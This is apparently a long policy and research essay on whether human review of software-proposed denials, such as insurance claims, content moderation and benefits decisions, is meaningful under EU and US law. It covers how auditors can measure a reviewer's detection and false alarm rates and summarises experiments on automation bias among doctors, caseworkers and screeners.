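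A failed Florida bill would have gone further. It would have required a qualified person to analyse each claim independently of the software before denying it, and the insurer to record who decided, when and on what basis. Such records would show more than a signature, although a careless reviewer could still fill them in.

The federal law ERISA requires private employers' health plans to give claims a "full and fair" review. Federal officials have not yet said how this phrase applies to AI. The Department of Labor sued a large plan administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need, which resembles what the doctor did. The administrator settled and paid into a compensation fund, so the case produced no ruling on how much review the law requires. Plans in which the employer pays medical bills itself are generally exempt from state insurance laws,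 and they include most workers with employer coverage.

Federal policy could weaken the state laws further. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws. His administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protections. Congressional Republicans had already tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years, but failed in 2025. In May 2026 KFF called it an open question whether the federal government can override state consumer protections in this area.

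### Platforms and high-risk systems

The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post without human involvement, provided it explains the removal. Under Article 17, the platform must state in the explanation whether it used automated means to find the post or to decide on it. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

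"Under the supervision of" could describe a moderator who reads each complaint or a manager who oversees a system that handles thousands. If a moderator rejects fifty complaints on one screen, as the doctor did with her denials, and opens none of the posts, the decisions are automated in substance and should fail the second part of the test. The platform could reply that he is qualified and was supervising. The article does not list the materials he must examine.

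The EU's AI Act deals mainly with system design. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a risk that the US insurance rules described above do not mention. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

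The doctor's screen could satisfy much of Article 14, even though she did not use it properly, because it linked to every record and let her reject any line. But its "select all" button made the software's proposal much easier to accept than to check, and a regulator could reasonably see this as a failure to guard against automation bias.

The Act may not apply to her anyway. Its list of high-risk uses includes eligibility for public benefits and the pricing of health insurance, but not the handling of health insurance claims. The Act also excludes simple software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover MiDAS and PxDx. The high-risk duties have not taken effect yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits and to 2 August 2028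 for AI in regulated products.

### Fifty denials under each test

The table assumes that each law applies to the doctor, which in several cases is doubtful.

| Test | What it requires of the reviewer | Likely result for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Authority, competence and consideration of all relevant data | The denials count as solely automated |
| CJEU in SCHUFA | No particular conduct; what matters is how strongly the outcome depends on a score from outside | The score is the decision if denials almost always follow it |
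| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement | Probably solely automated |
| California privacy rules | Understanding of the output, analysis of relevant information, authority | No human involvement |
| Medicare Advantage rule | Relevant expertise; the plan must consider the individual patient | Passes on expertise, doubtful on the rest |
| Medicaid managed care rule | Appropriate expertise | Probably passes |
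| California's SB 1120 | A licence, clinical competence and review of the patient's history and circumstances | Unlawful denials |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified supervision of complaints, with more than automated means | Doubtful |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A real opportunity to understand and override the system | May pass, depending on the screen's design |

If the doctor opens every record and spends five minutes on each, the batch takes more than four hours and she meets most of these tests. SCHUFA could still be a problem for an outside vendor if nearly all her decisions followed the vendor's score.

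If the insurer instead disciplined doctors who reject too many proposals, the reviewing doctor would have formal authority to disagree but good reason not to use it. The European guidelines give a regulator grounds to object, since they require her authority to be more than a gesture. Schwarcz points out that the state physician-review laws do not specify whether a reviewer needs protection from retaliation.

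A regulator can check compliance with most of the US rules on paper by looking at the reviewer's name and licence. The GDPR requires more, because the organisation must demonstrate that it complies. Texas's commissioner could get similar evidence by using the state's inspection power. At least 25 states have also issued guidance, based on a bulletin from the state insurance regulators' association, that insurers should expect questions about how they test and use their AI and what outcomes it produces. Colorado requires health insurers, among others, to file annual compliance reports under its rules against biased algorithms. The state guidance and Colorado's reports produce evidence about the AI system, but a regulator would still need separate evidence about the reviewer.

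That evidence is hard to specify in a statute. Schwarcz argues that meaningful review is a quality of thought, which a regulator can observe only indirectly. A reviewer could meet a five-minute minimum by leaving each file open for five minutes, or meet a requirement to access the full record by opening it without reading it. Written reasons are no longer strong proof, since generative AI can write them. Still, each requirement would make the doctor's one-minute batch impossible or force the insurer to falsify its records, and this alone might stop the worst practices.

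### Whether a correct denial can still be a wrong

Suppose one of the fifty patients challenges her denial, and an independent doctor finds that it was correct. Only a few US states would let her sue her insurer for poor handling alone. In the rest, a policyholder can sue for bad faith, which allows damages beyond the unpaid benefit, but she must at least show that the insurer wrongly denied coverage.

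Courts developed bad-faith law because ordinary contract law gave insurers little reason to pay valid claims. The extra damages it allows work like the fine in the earlier calculation, but they don't penalize an insurer for a correct denial that nobody reviewed.

Schwarcz argues that an automated denial without meaningful human review injures the patient even when the denial is correct. An organisation with power over her has judged her without any person considering her situation or hearing what she had to say, even if she uploaded documents. Insurance is also sold as a promise of help at a bad moment, and an automated refusal may break that promise even if the insurer owes no money. In most cases she cannot find out whether a person looked at her claim, which makes both injuries worse. Schwarcz wants courts to treat heavily automated denials without meaningful review as strong evidence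 of bad faith. He suggests that some states might allow bad-faith lawsuits even when the denial was correct.

Schwarcz relies on research begun by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, which found that people in courts, workplaces and encounters with the police care about fair treatment apart from whether they win. They also accept bad results more readily when they consider the process fair. In a recent experiment, people regarded judges' decisions as less legitimate and less fair as AI's role in them grew. This evidence makes the injury believable, but people may expect less from an insurer than from a judge, and Schwarcz concedes that many policyholders start with modest expectations. He also acknowledges that some people feel understood by AI chatbots, but answers that a person who consults a chatbot keeps control of her own life, whereas an insurer imposes its decision on her.

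The argument better supports giving patients an explanation and a chance to respond than reviewing their files without contacting them. If the doctor had read all fifty files, the patients would still not have spoken to anyone, and their letters might have looked the same. Calling a patient to ask what the file had left out would do more to make the patient feel heard, and Schwarcz calls for communication with policyholders as well as review.

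US law already recognises some injuries of this kind. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that courts should ordinarily correct a sentence based on a miscalculated guideline range, even though the judge might impose the same sentence again. Schwarcz compares this to software that proposes a denial, because in both cases a faulty starting point can bias the human decision towards it. But the error in the sentencing case was a miscalculation, so a patient whose claim the software assessed correctly has a weaker complaint.

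The main argument against requiring human review is that accuracy matters more than who decides. A patient who needs treatment gains nothing from a careful human who wrongly refuses it. Schwarcz accepts that AI may often be more reliable than people, and that people working with AI often do worse than AI alone because they reject correct outputs. A review requirement could therefore make decisions less accurate even if it made the procedure fairer.

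However, overall accuracy can hide who is harmed by the errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 20 of the wrong denials but also reverse 40 of the 950 correct ones. Total errors rise from 50 to 70, since 30 wrong denials remain and the insurer now pays 40 claims it did not owe. Yet 20 more patients get care they were entitled to. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong denial is than a wrong payment. When reviewers can only reverse denials, mistaken reversals cost the insurer money and eventually raise premiums, but they don't deny anyone care.

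Defenders of automation can also argue that customers should be free to choose cheaper insurance with fewer human checks. Schwarcz replies that when customers buy a policy, they know very little about how insurers handle claims. He also notes that no insurer seems to advertise lower prices for fully automated claims decisions. The lack of such advertising is weak evidence of what customers want, since few companies would advertise how they refuse claims even if the savings were large. His point about what customers know is stronger, because they cannot choose between review practices that insurers keep secret.

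Lawsuits about review could also be expensive. Whether a doctor exercised real judgment is a question of fact, so a court may need internal records and testimony to decide it. If an insurer sent thousands of claims through the same process, the policyholders could sue together, as policyholders in the nH Predict and PxDx cases are trying to do. Even an insurer with a sound process might settle to avoid the risk. Schwarcz expects courts to begin with extreme cases, in which reviewers lack the time, information, authority or incentive to disagree, and to work out the rest gradually. The doctor's one-minute batch would be one of the extreme cases.

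If her fifty patients were insured through private employers, though, a state court could not hear their bad-faith claims, because ERISA displaces such claims for the more than 150 million people with this coverage. They can sue under federal law for the benefits their plan owes them, but not for damages over how the plan handled the claim. A patient whose denial was correct would therefore recover nothing, and only Congress or federal regulators could change that.

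## How to measure whether a reviewer changes anything

Suppose software proposes 10,000 denials, of which 1,000 are wrong. One reviewer reverses 500 of the 10,000 at random, so he catches about 50 errors and also reverses about 450 correct denials. Another reviewer reads the files and reverses 500 denials, all of them wrong. Both have an override rate of 5%, so a regulator who saw only that figure could not tell them apart. Their detection rates, meaning the share of wrong denials each reversed, are about 5% for the first reviewer and 50% for the second.

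The detection rate can also mislead on its own. A reviewer who reversed half of all denials at random would catch 500 errors too, but would also reverse 4,500 correct denials. An audit therefore needs the false alarm rate as well, which is the share of correct denials that the reviewer reverses.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 500 at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
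| Reverses 500 real errors | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| Reverses 5,000 at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the detection and false alarm rates are equal, the reviewer is doing no better than chance. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to detect errors (sensitivity) from their readiness to report one (response bias). A standard measure of sensitivity is

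d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. A doctor who catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.64. If her manager starts criticising overrides, she may want stronger evidence before she makes one. Suppose her false alarm rate falls to 1% while her d′ stays the same. Her detection rate then drops to about 25%. She is as able as before, so the remedy is to change how the manager treats overrides, since more training would address the wrong problem.

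### What override rates and review times can show

An override rate becomes more useful once someone has measured how often the software is wrong. A reviewer can't catch more errors than the number of denials she reverses, so

detection rate ≤ override rate / error rate.

In the example the ceiling is 5% / 10% = 50%, which only the careful reviewer reaches. The same formula applies to VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, cites an external audit that found police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have corrected every wrong recommendation if 5% were wrong, but at most a quarter of them if 20% were.

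*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This rule is right for long runs of decisions but too strict for short ones. If 10% of the machine's proposals are wrong and a doctor catches half of those, she has about an 8% chance of finding nothing to override in a batch of fifty. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 78%. Over 10,000 proposals it is practically zero in both cases, so a regulator should ask for months of decisions.

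A high override rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures, because many corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight.

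An average of 1.2 seconds per denial rules out careful review, but a longer review time wouldn't confirm it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an AI agent's programming work, distinguishes three easily confused kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful people believed they were. Behavioural oversight is whether they looked for evidence beyond the agent's first output. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a defect that the researchers had planted. Review times and records of opened files are evidence of behavioural oversight.

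### Blind second review

The most direct way to estimate the detection rate in real work is to have experts decide a random sample of the reviewer's cases again, without seeing the software's proposal or the reviewer's decision. The sample must include denials that the reviewer confirmed, since all the missed errors are among those. The EDPS describes a similar safeguard in which two people judge a case at the same time without knowing each other's answer. However, the software's proposal may mislead both people if they can see it.

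The main drawback is the expert time required. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, which here means 1,000 files containing about 100 errors. At twenty minutes per file, the experts would need more than 330 hours. If the reviewer caught half of the errors, the estimate of the share caught would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. More accurate software makes the reviewer's effect harder to measure, because the sample contains fewer errors. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, the same sample would contain about ten errors and the margin would be about thirty points.

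Concentrating on doubtful cases is a sensible way for auditors to catch errors in less time. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to audit as few decisions as possible while limiting the share of errors that escape, using a signal such as the AI's stated confidence to choose cases. It counts an error as escaped only if nobody audits that decision. If audits reach 90% of errors but auditors recognise only half of those, 55% of all errors still get through. Auditors' results on doubtful cases also don't give the detection rate for the whole queue.

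The experts will also make mistakes, which can badly distort the result. Suppose they misjudge 5% of files, independently of the reviewer. If they re-examined all 10,000 proposals, they would recognise 950 of the 1,000 wrong denials and wrongly label 450 correct denials as errors, giving 1,400 apparent errors. The careful reviewer reversed 475 of these, so her measured detection rate would be 34% instead of 50%. If only 100 of the 10,000 denials were wrong and she caught 50, her measured rate would be 8%, because most of the apparent errors would be the experts' mistakes.

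A 5% error rate may be optimistic for hard cases. Humana's seven reviewers split four to three over one hospital admission, and *AI, Meet Human* (2024) notes that people who oversee AI often disagree on the correct answer. Sometimes the standard itself is in dispute. In an example discussed in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), hiring software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. This is unfair by the provider's own benchmark, but the person overseeing the system may have to decide whether it really is.

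An insurer can ask several experts to judge each file and calculate the detection rate only for denials that all of them consider wrong. This excludes many correct denials that would otherwise be counted as errors, but it probably makes the reviewer look better than she is, because errors that every expert recognises tend to be easier to catch. The insurer should therefore also publish the number of files on which the experts disagreed.

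### Planted errors

Airports know the right answer when they test baggage screeners because they make up the threats. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether he caught or missed one. An insurer could similarly take old files in which an outside doctor had overturned the denial, disguise the patients' identities and put the files back in the queue. It would also need to add some correct denials, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every planted case would get a perfect score.

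A hundred planted errors give about the same precision as the blind review of 1,000 files and add only 1% to a queue of 10,000. The insurer must make sure no planted case leads to a real denial letter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test becomes an incident if it takes effect in a live system.

The results depend on which errors the insurer plants. Suppose 80% of real errors are subtle and the reviewer catches 40% of them, while the other 20% are obvious and she catches 90%. Her true detection rate is 50%, but a test with only obvious errors would put it at 90%. Old appeals are a convenient source of errors to plant, but patients choose which denials to challenge, so these errors may not resemble the ones that nobody contests. The insurer also can't plant kinds of errors it has never noticed.

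Reviewers may also learn to spot the tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends covert testers through airport checkpoints, and its page *Covert Testing* says the testers move to harder tests once officers consistently discover their methods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has called the results of such tests a questionable way to assess screeners, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. GAO's *Aviation Security* says the TSA has improved the tests but should choose more of them according to risk. For an insurer, that would mean planting the most common or most harmful errors, even if others are easier to write.

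### A judgement before the software's

Another method is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the software's proposal. The insurer can then see how often she changes her mind.

Suppose that the reviewer would reverse 700 of the 1,000 wrong denials without help, but reverses only 500 after seeing the software's proposals. The 200 correct reversals she no longer makes are a measure of automation bias. But suppose she would also have reversed 900 of the 9,000 correct denials on her own, and reverses only 90 after seeing the proposals. Her total mistakes then fall from 1,200 to 590, even though 200 more patients wrongly lose coverage. The insurer still needs experts or known answers to tell which of her changed decisions are right.

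This method loses much of the time the software was supposed to save, since the reviewer has to work out each case herself. An insurer could limit it to a random 5% of files, but she may be more careful with those than with the rest. Her first judgement also isn't independent if the software has already selected or summarised the medical records for her.

### Similar cases, different reviewers

If an insurer assigns cases at random, its reviewers should receive about the same share of wrong proposals, so large differences in their override rates come from the reviewers. If one overrides 2% of proposals and another 12%, their error rates must add up to at least ten percentage points, whatever the right decisions were. Random assignment takes almost no extra work when software already distributes the cases, but the insurer can't use it to compare a heart specialist with a cancer specialist,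 because they review different kinds of cases.

The two reviewers in the opening example have the same 5% override rate, but comparing what happens to their cases afterwards can distinguish them. Suppose patients appeal 20% of wrong denials and win every time, while correct denials always stand. With no review, there would be 200 successful appeals. The random reviewer misses 950 errors, which lead to 190 successful appeals, and the careful reviewer misses 500, which lead to 100. These reductions of 5% and 50% match the reviewers' detection rates, even though patients appeal only a fifth of the errors.

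This comparison works only if the errors that patients challenge are about as hard for reviewers to catch as the errors they don't challenge. If patients and reviewers both notice mainly the obvious errors, it makes review look more effective than it is. Leaving a group of denials unreviewed would also be illegal under many rules on medical necessity. Without that group, the insurer can learn which reviewer misses fewer errors, but not what share of the errors each one catches.

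### Testing review before relying on it

Regulators could require such tests before an agency relies on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight, and found that none required agencies to evaluate how well people worked with an algorithm before adopting it. Green concluded from earlier research that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies expect. They accept wrong outputs, and when they override the system they often make the decision worse. He also argued that agencies use human oversight to justify flawed systems and then blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

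Green would presume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows otherwise. Developers would first run cheap experiments with ordinary people, then test the staff who would do the reviewing. The agency would have to publish its case for the system and win approval from the public or an elected body. After launch, it would keep monitoring the reviewers.

Green may be too pessimistic about the review of denials. Much of his evidence on harmful overrides concerns judges, who can detain a defendant despite a recommendation to release him. A reviewer who can only confirm or reverse a denial can't hurt the patient in that way. The research is also less uniform than his conclusion suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes the results as mixed, and Green himself cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an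 algorithm's errors.

Green's case for testing still holds despite these objections, because mixed results are a reason to test each system separately. But the test should include a fair comparison, since people working without software make mistakes too. An agency that leaves decisions to them until its reviewers pass a test may wrongly deny more people in the meantime. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest measuring a system's performance with and without oversight. Adding a group of staff who work without the software would show whether the agency should use it.

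The practical objection to empirical tests is their cost. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) suggest starting with a cheaper checklist, which asks, for example, whether the reviewer has had training and has a stop button, and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. However, a doctor who approves fifty denials in a minute could get a clear pass on such a checklist, so no empirical test would follow. It would be safer to run empirical tests on a random selection of systems, whatever their checklists show.

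Someone also has to decide what detection rate is good enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Catching half the errors might be acceptable when the claim is for a $350 blood test, but not when a denial would end a patient's rehabilitation. An average can hide a group that gets almost no protection. If a reviewer catches 480 of 800 errors in English-language records but only 20 of 200 in translated ones, her overall detection rate is 50%, but her rate for translated records is 10%.

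### Which evidence comes closest

Researchers and courts rarely have the detection rate for a working insurer, platform or agency. The table ranks the evidence they do have by how close it comes to measuring that rate.

| Evidence | What it reveals about detection |
|---|---|
| Experiments with known errors | The rate itself, though usually outside the reviewers' normal work |
| Expert re-examination of randomly chosen real cases | Errors that got past review, and the rate itself if the sample includes overrides |
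| Appeals and restored posts | Some missed errors, among the decisions that people challenged |
| Internal override counts and review times | A ceiling on the rate if the error rate is known, and sometimes proof that careful review was impossible |
| Reviewers' own accounts | Working conditions and how careful reviewers believe they are |

The federal audit that found 13% of sampled Medicare Advantage denials to be wrong is an example of expert re-examination. It counted the errors left after review but not those reviewers had stopped, so we can't tell from the 13% whether reviewers caught almost none of the original errors or most of them.

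Evidence lower in the table can still settle a particular case. If an insurer's logs show that its doctors never opened the medical records, the doctors could not have caught an error visible only in those records. An experiment on volunteers can't establish what those doctors did.

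## Experiments on people who check machine decisions

Experiments with planted errors often include people who decide without the machine's output. This comparison helps separate mistakes caused by that output from mistakes people would make anyway because the case is hard.

### Pilots and flight simulators

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested people on a simulated flight task. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with a computer aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions, and was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only the flight instruments did better than those with the aid.

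Later research distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong recommendation. A reviewer who confirms a denial that the machine wrongly proposed makes a commission error.

Students in a basic simulator are poor stand-ins for professionals, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers also studied pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. When these pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An insurer's doctor could similarly give an honest but false account of what she checked.

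### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians could correct an AI model with a built-in bias. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They first judged two patients without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's. One biased model treated signs of age, such as bone density, as evidence of pneumonia.

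The clinicians made the correct diagnosis 73.0% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, a serious loss equal to about 15% of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

An experiment with 27 radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed them 50 mammograms with what they believed were a new AI product's ratings. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

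| Radiologists' experience | When the AI's rating was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops look large partly because they compare performance after wrong advice with performance after correct advice. The clinicians in the earlier experiment lost 11.3 points compared with having no advice, whereas the radiologists' drops also include the loss of the help that correct advice gave them. Still, even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI was wrong.

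The table gives some support to laws that require a reviewer with relevant expertise. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast cancer assessments, also found that doctors with more training were much less susceptible, but it involved only about 20 residents. Expertise probably helps a reviewer most when the case is in her own field, and a licence alone doesn't guarantee that it is.

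Newer trials use language models, which give advice in fluent prose. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out to test doctors who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. The doctors worked at several medical institutions in Pakistan and had training in AI. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an abstract for a talk at the Saudi university KAUST, reports that accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when the model gave a confident but incorrect diagnosis.

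The sources differ on what the 14 points measure. KAUST's abstract compares the misled doctors with unassisted ones, but the abstract of the trial paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares them with doctors who received error-free AI advice. If the second description is right, the misled doctors may have done little worse than they would have alone.

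People also struggle to tell good influence from bad. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI improved accuracy overall, though 26 students got worse while 65 got better. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the unaffected students did. Students who had abandoned a better answer could recognise that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not that it had misled them.

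### Caseworkers and a benefits chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with people who work on public benefits. They write that few studies of people working with language models have involved experts in the public or nonprofit sector. Their 125 participants worked for nonprofits in Los Angeles and helped people apply for benefits such as SNAP, the US food assistance programme.

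In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about an imaginary client, such as whether a pensioner could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance, so they could make each caseworker's chatbot anywhere from 53% to 100% accurate. This also makes the results less dependent on how good any particular language model was in 2025.

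The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers scored about 27 points higher with a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate, and 8 points higher with chatbots that were 53% to 73% accurate. To measure the effect of individual suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. They rated each question's difficulty by how well the control group did on it.

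| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Caseworkers would have answered most of these questions wrong anyway, so the last column does not show that they almost always trusted the chatbot when it was wrong. On hard questions, a wrong suggestion raised the share of wrong answers only from 78% to 87%. On easy questions, it raised the share from 25% to 70%, so the chatbot caused most of those wrong answers. The result for easy questions is imprecise because it is based on only four questions.

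A caseworker who doesn't know the rule needs training or a manual, while one who knows the rule but drops it when the chatbot disagrees may need a reason to trust her own judgment. An insurer that finds its doctors missing errors should find out whether they lack knowledge or are deferring to the machine before it redesigns their screens.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice, giving a wrong answer to 27% of the questions for which the chatbot had suggested the right answer. When the chatbots were 80% to 93% accurate, caseworkers scored only about 73%, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

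A multiple-choice test understates how often people spot a bad suggestion, because a caseworker could reject it and then pick another wrong answer. A reviewer who rejects a wrong denial has only one alternative. Gosciak and colleagues also tested caseworkers who advise applicants and cover many programmes. The government staff who approve or deny SNAP applications have more training in the programme's rules and might reject more bad suggestions.

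### Recruiters and bankers who ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nearly the opposite of automation bias in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models to predict how well an applicant would perform.

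Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group had no AI. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, and that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

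Even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

Without AI, the professionals had slightly favoured women. The discriminatory generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians, while the fair model removed the gender difference. The generic model's influence was weak, but it changed who got chosen because it pushed in the same direction in every choice. The professionals overrode the AI very often, which would have looked like active oversight in a company's statistics, but this did not stop the discrimination.

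The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm's advice even when it is good. They also wrote in EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy research blog, that overseers "largely ignored" the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements are true, but the second matters more to anyone relying on reviewers to catch discrimination.

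Gaudeul and colleagues also cite earlier research, including work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on public sector decisions, about people who rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. They conclude that their own participants did this too, but the evidence is mixed, because the professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. If claims reviewers do rely on AI selectively, a doctor who already suspects that a treatment is overused would be least likely to question the denials that most need scrutiny.

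### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A screener then needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

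After launch, the county found that a fault had made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values. Screeners had therefore seen some wrong scores, although most scores were equal or close to the right ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done.

The screeners treated cases with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. They were also about as likely to investigate a case that should have been a mandatory screen-in when its displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was not.

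The investigations supported many of these decisions. When the screeners sent a case for investigation and its displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, social workers offered the family services more than half the time. They did so in 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

Wrong denials, however, are more like scores that are too high, because in both the system wrongly recommends action against someone. The screeners were less successful with inflated scores, and were clearly less likely to investigate those cases only in the highest range of scores. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 43% of those that carried it by mistake. Treating 43% as the detection rate and slightly under 34% as the false alarm rate gives a d′ of only about 0.3.

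That figure probably understates the screeners' skill. They could have good reasons to close a case whose high score was correct, such as a recent investigation of the same family, so those closures were not necessarily mistakes. The corrected score is also only a better estimate of risk, so some families it rated as low-risk may have needed help.

De-Arteaga and colleagues identified several things that may have helped the screeners:

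- They heard the allegation from the caller, which gave them information beyond the government records behind the score.
- They could look up those records themselves, including the correct values for many of the inputs that the fault had turned into zeros.
- They had time to inspect the records.
- They had learned to decide without a score, so they knew how to interpret the raw data.
- They could disagree with the tool, although closing a mandatory case took a supervisor's approval.

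The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they don't know which ones mattered most. The first two seem the most important for denials. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials without seeing patient records, and Michigan's staff worked from the same logic trees as the program they were supposed to check. Neither group had a second source to check the software against.

The type of error also matters. A screener could see that a family had a long history in the records and wonder why the score was low. If the tool had used the right records but weighted them wrongly, she would have had much less to notice. The fourth condition may disappear over time, because new screeners learn the job with the score already on the screen.

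*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, gives stronger evidence that people and an algorithm can do well together. Teams of about five child protection workers in a US county decided which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could look at a similar score from 1 to 20, and did so in at least 73% of these decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children in these families than in the control group, even though the teams investigated about the same share of cases.

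The teams did not achieve this by simply investigating more high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score led the teams to consider things it did not measure, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone. This comparison rests on modelling because the law and practical constraints ruled out an algorithm-only group.

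These workers used the score only as advice. They had their own information, discussed each case and chose the outcome. A reviewer confirming a list of denials may have the same legal authority but none of those advantages.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

#### Deciding before seeing the output

People rely less on an AI's recommendation when they have to decide before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for software flaws. Psychologists call this requirement a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about the case first. But relying less on the AI does not always improve detection, and it can raise the false alarm rate.

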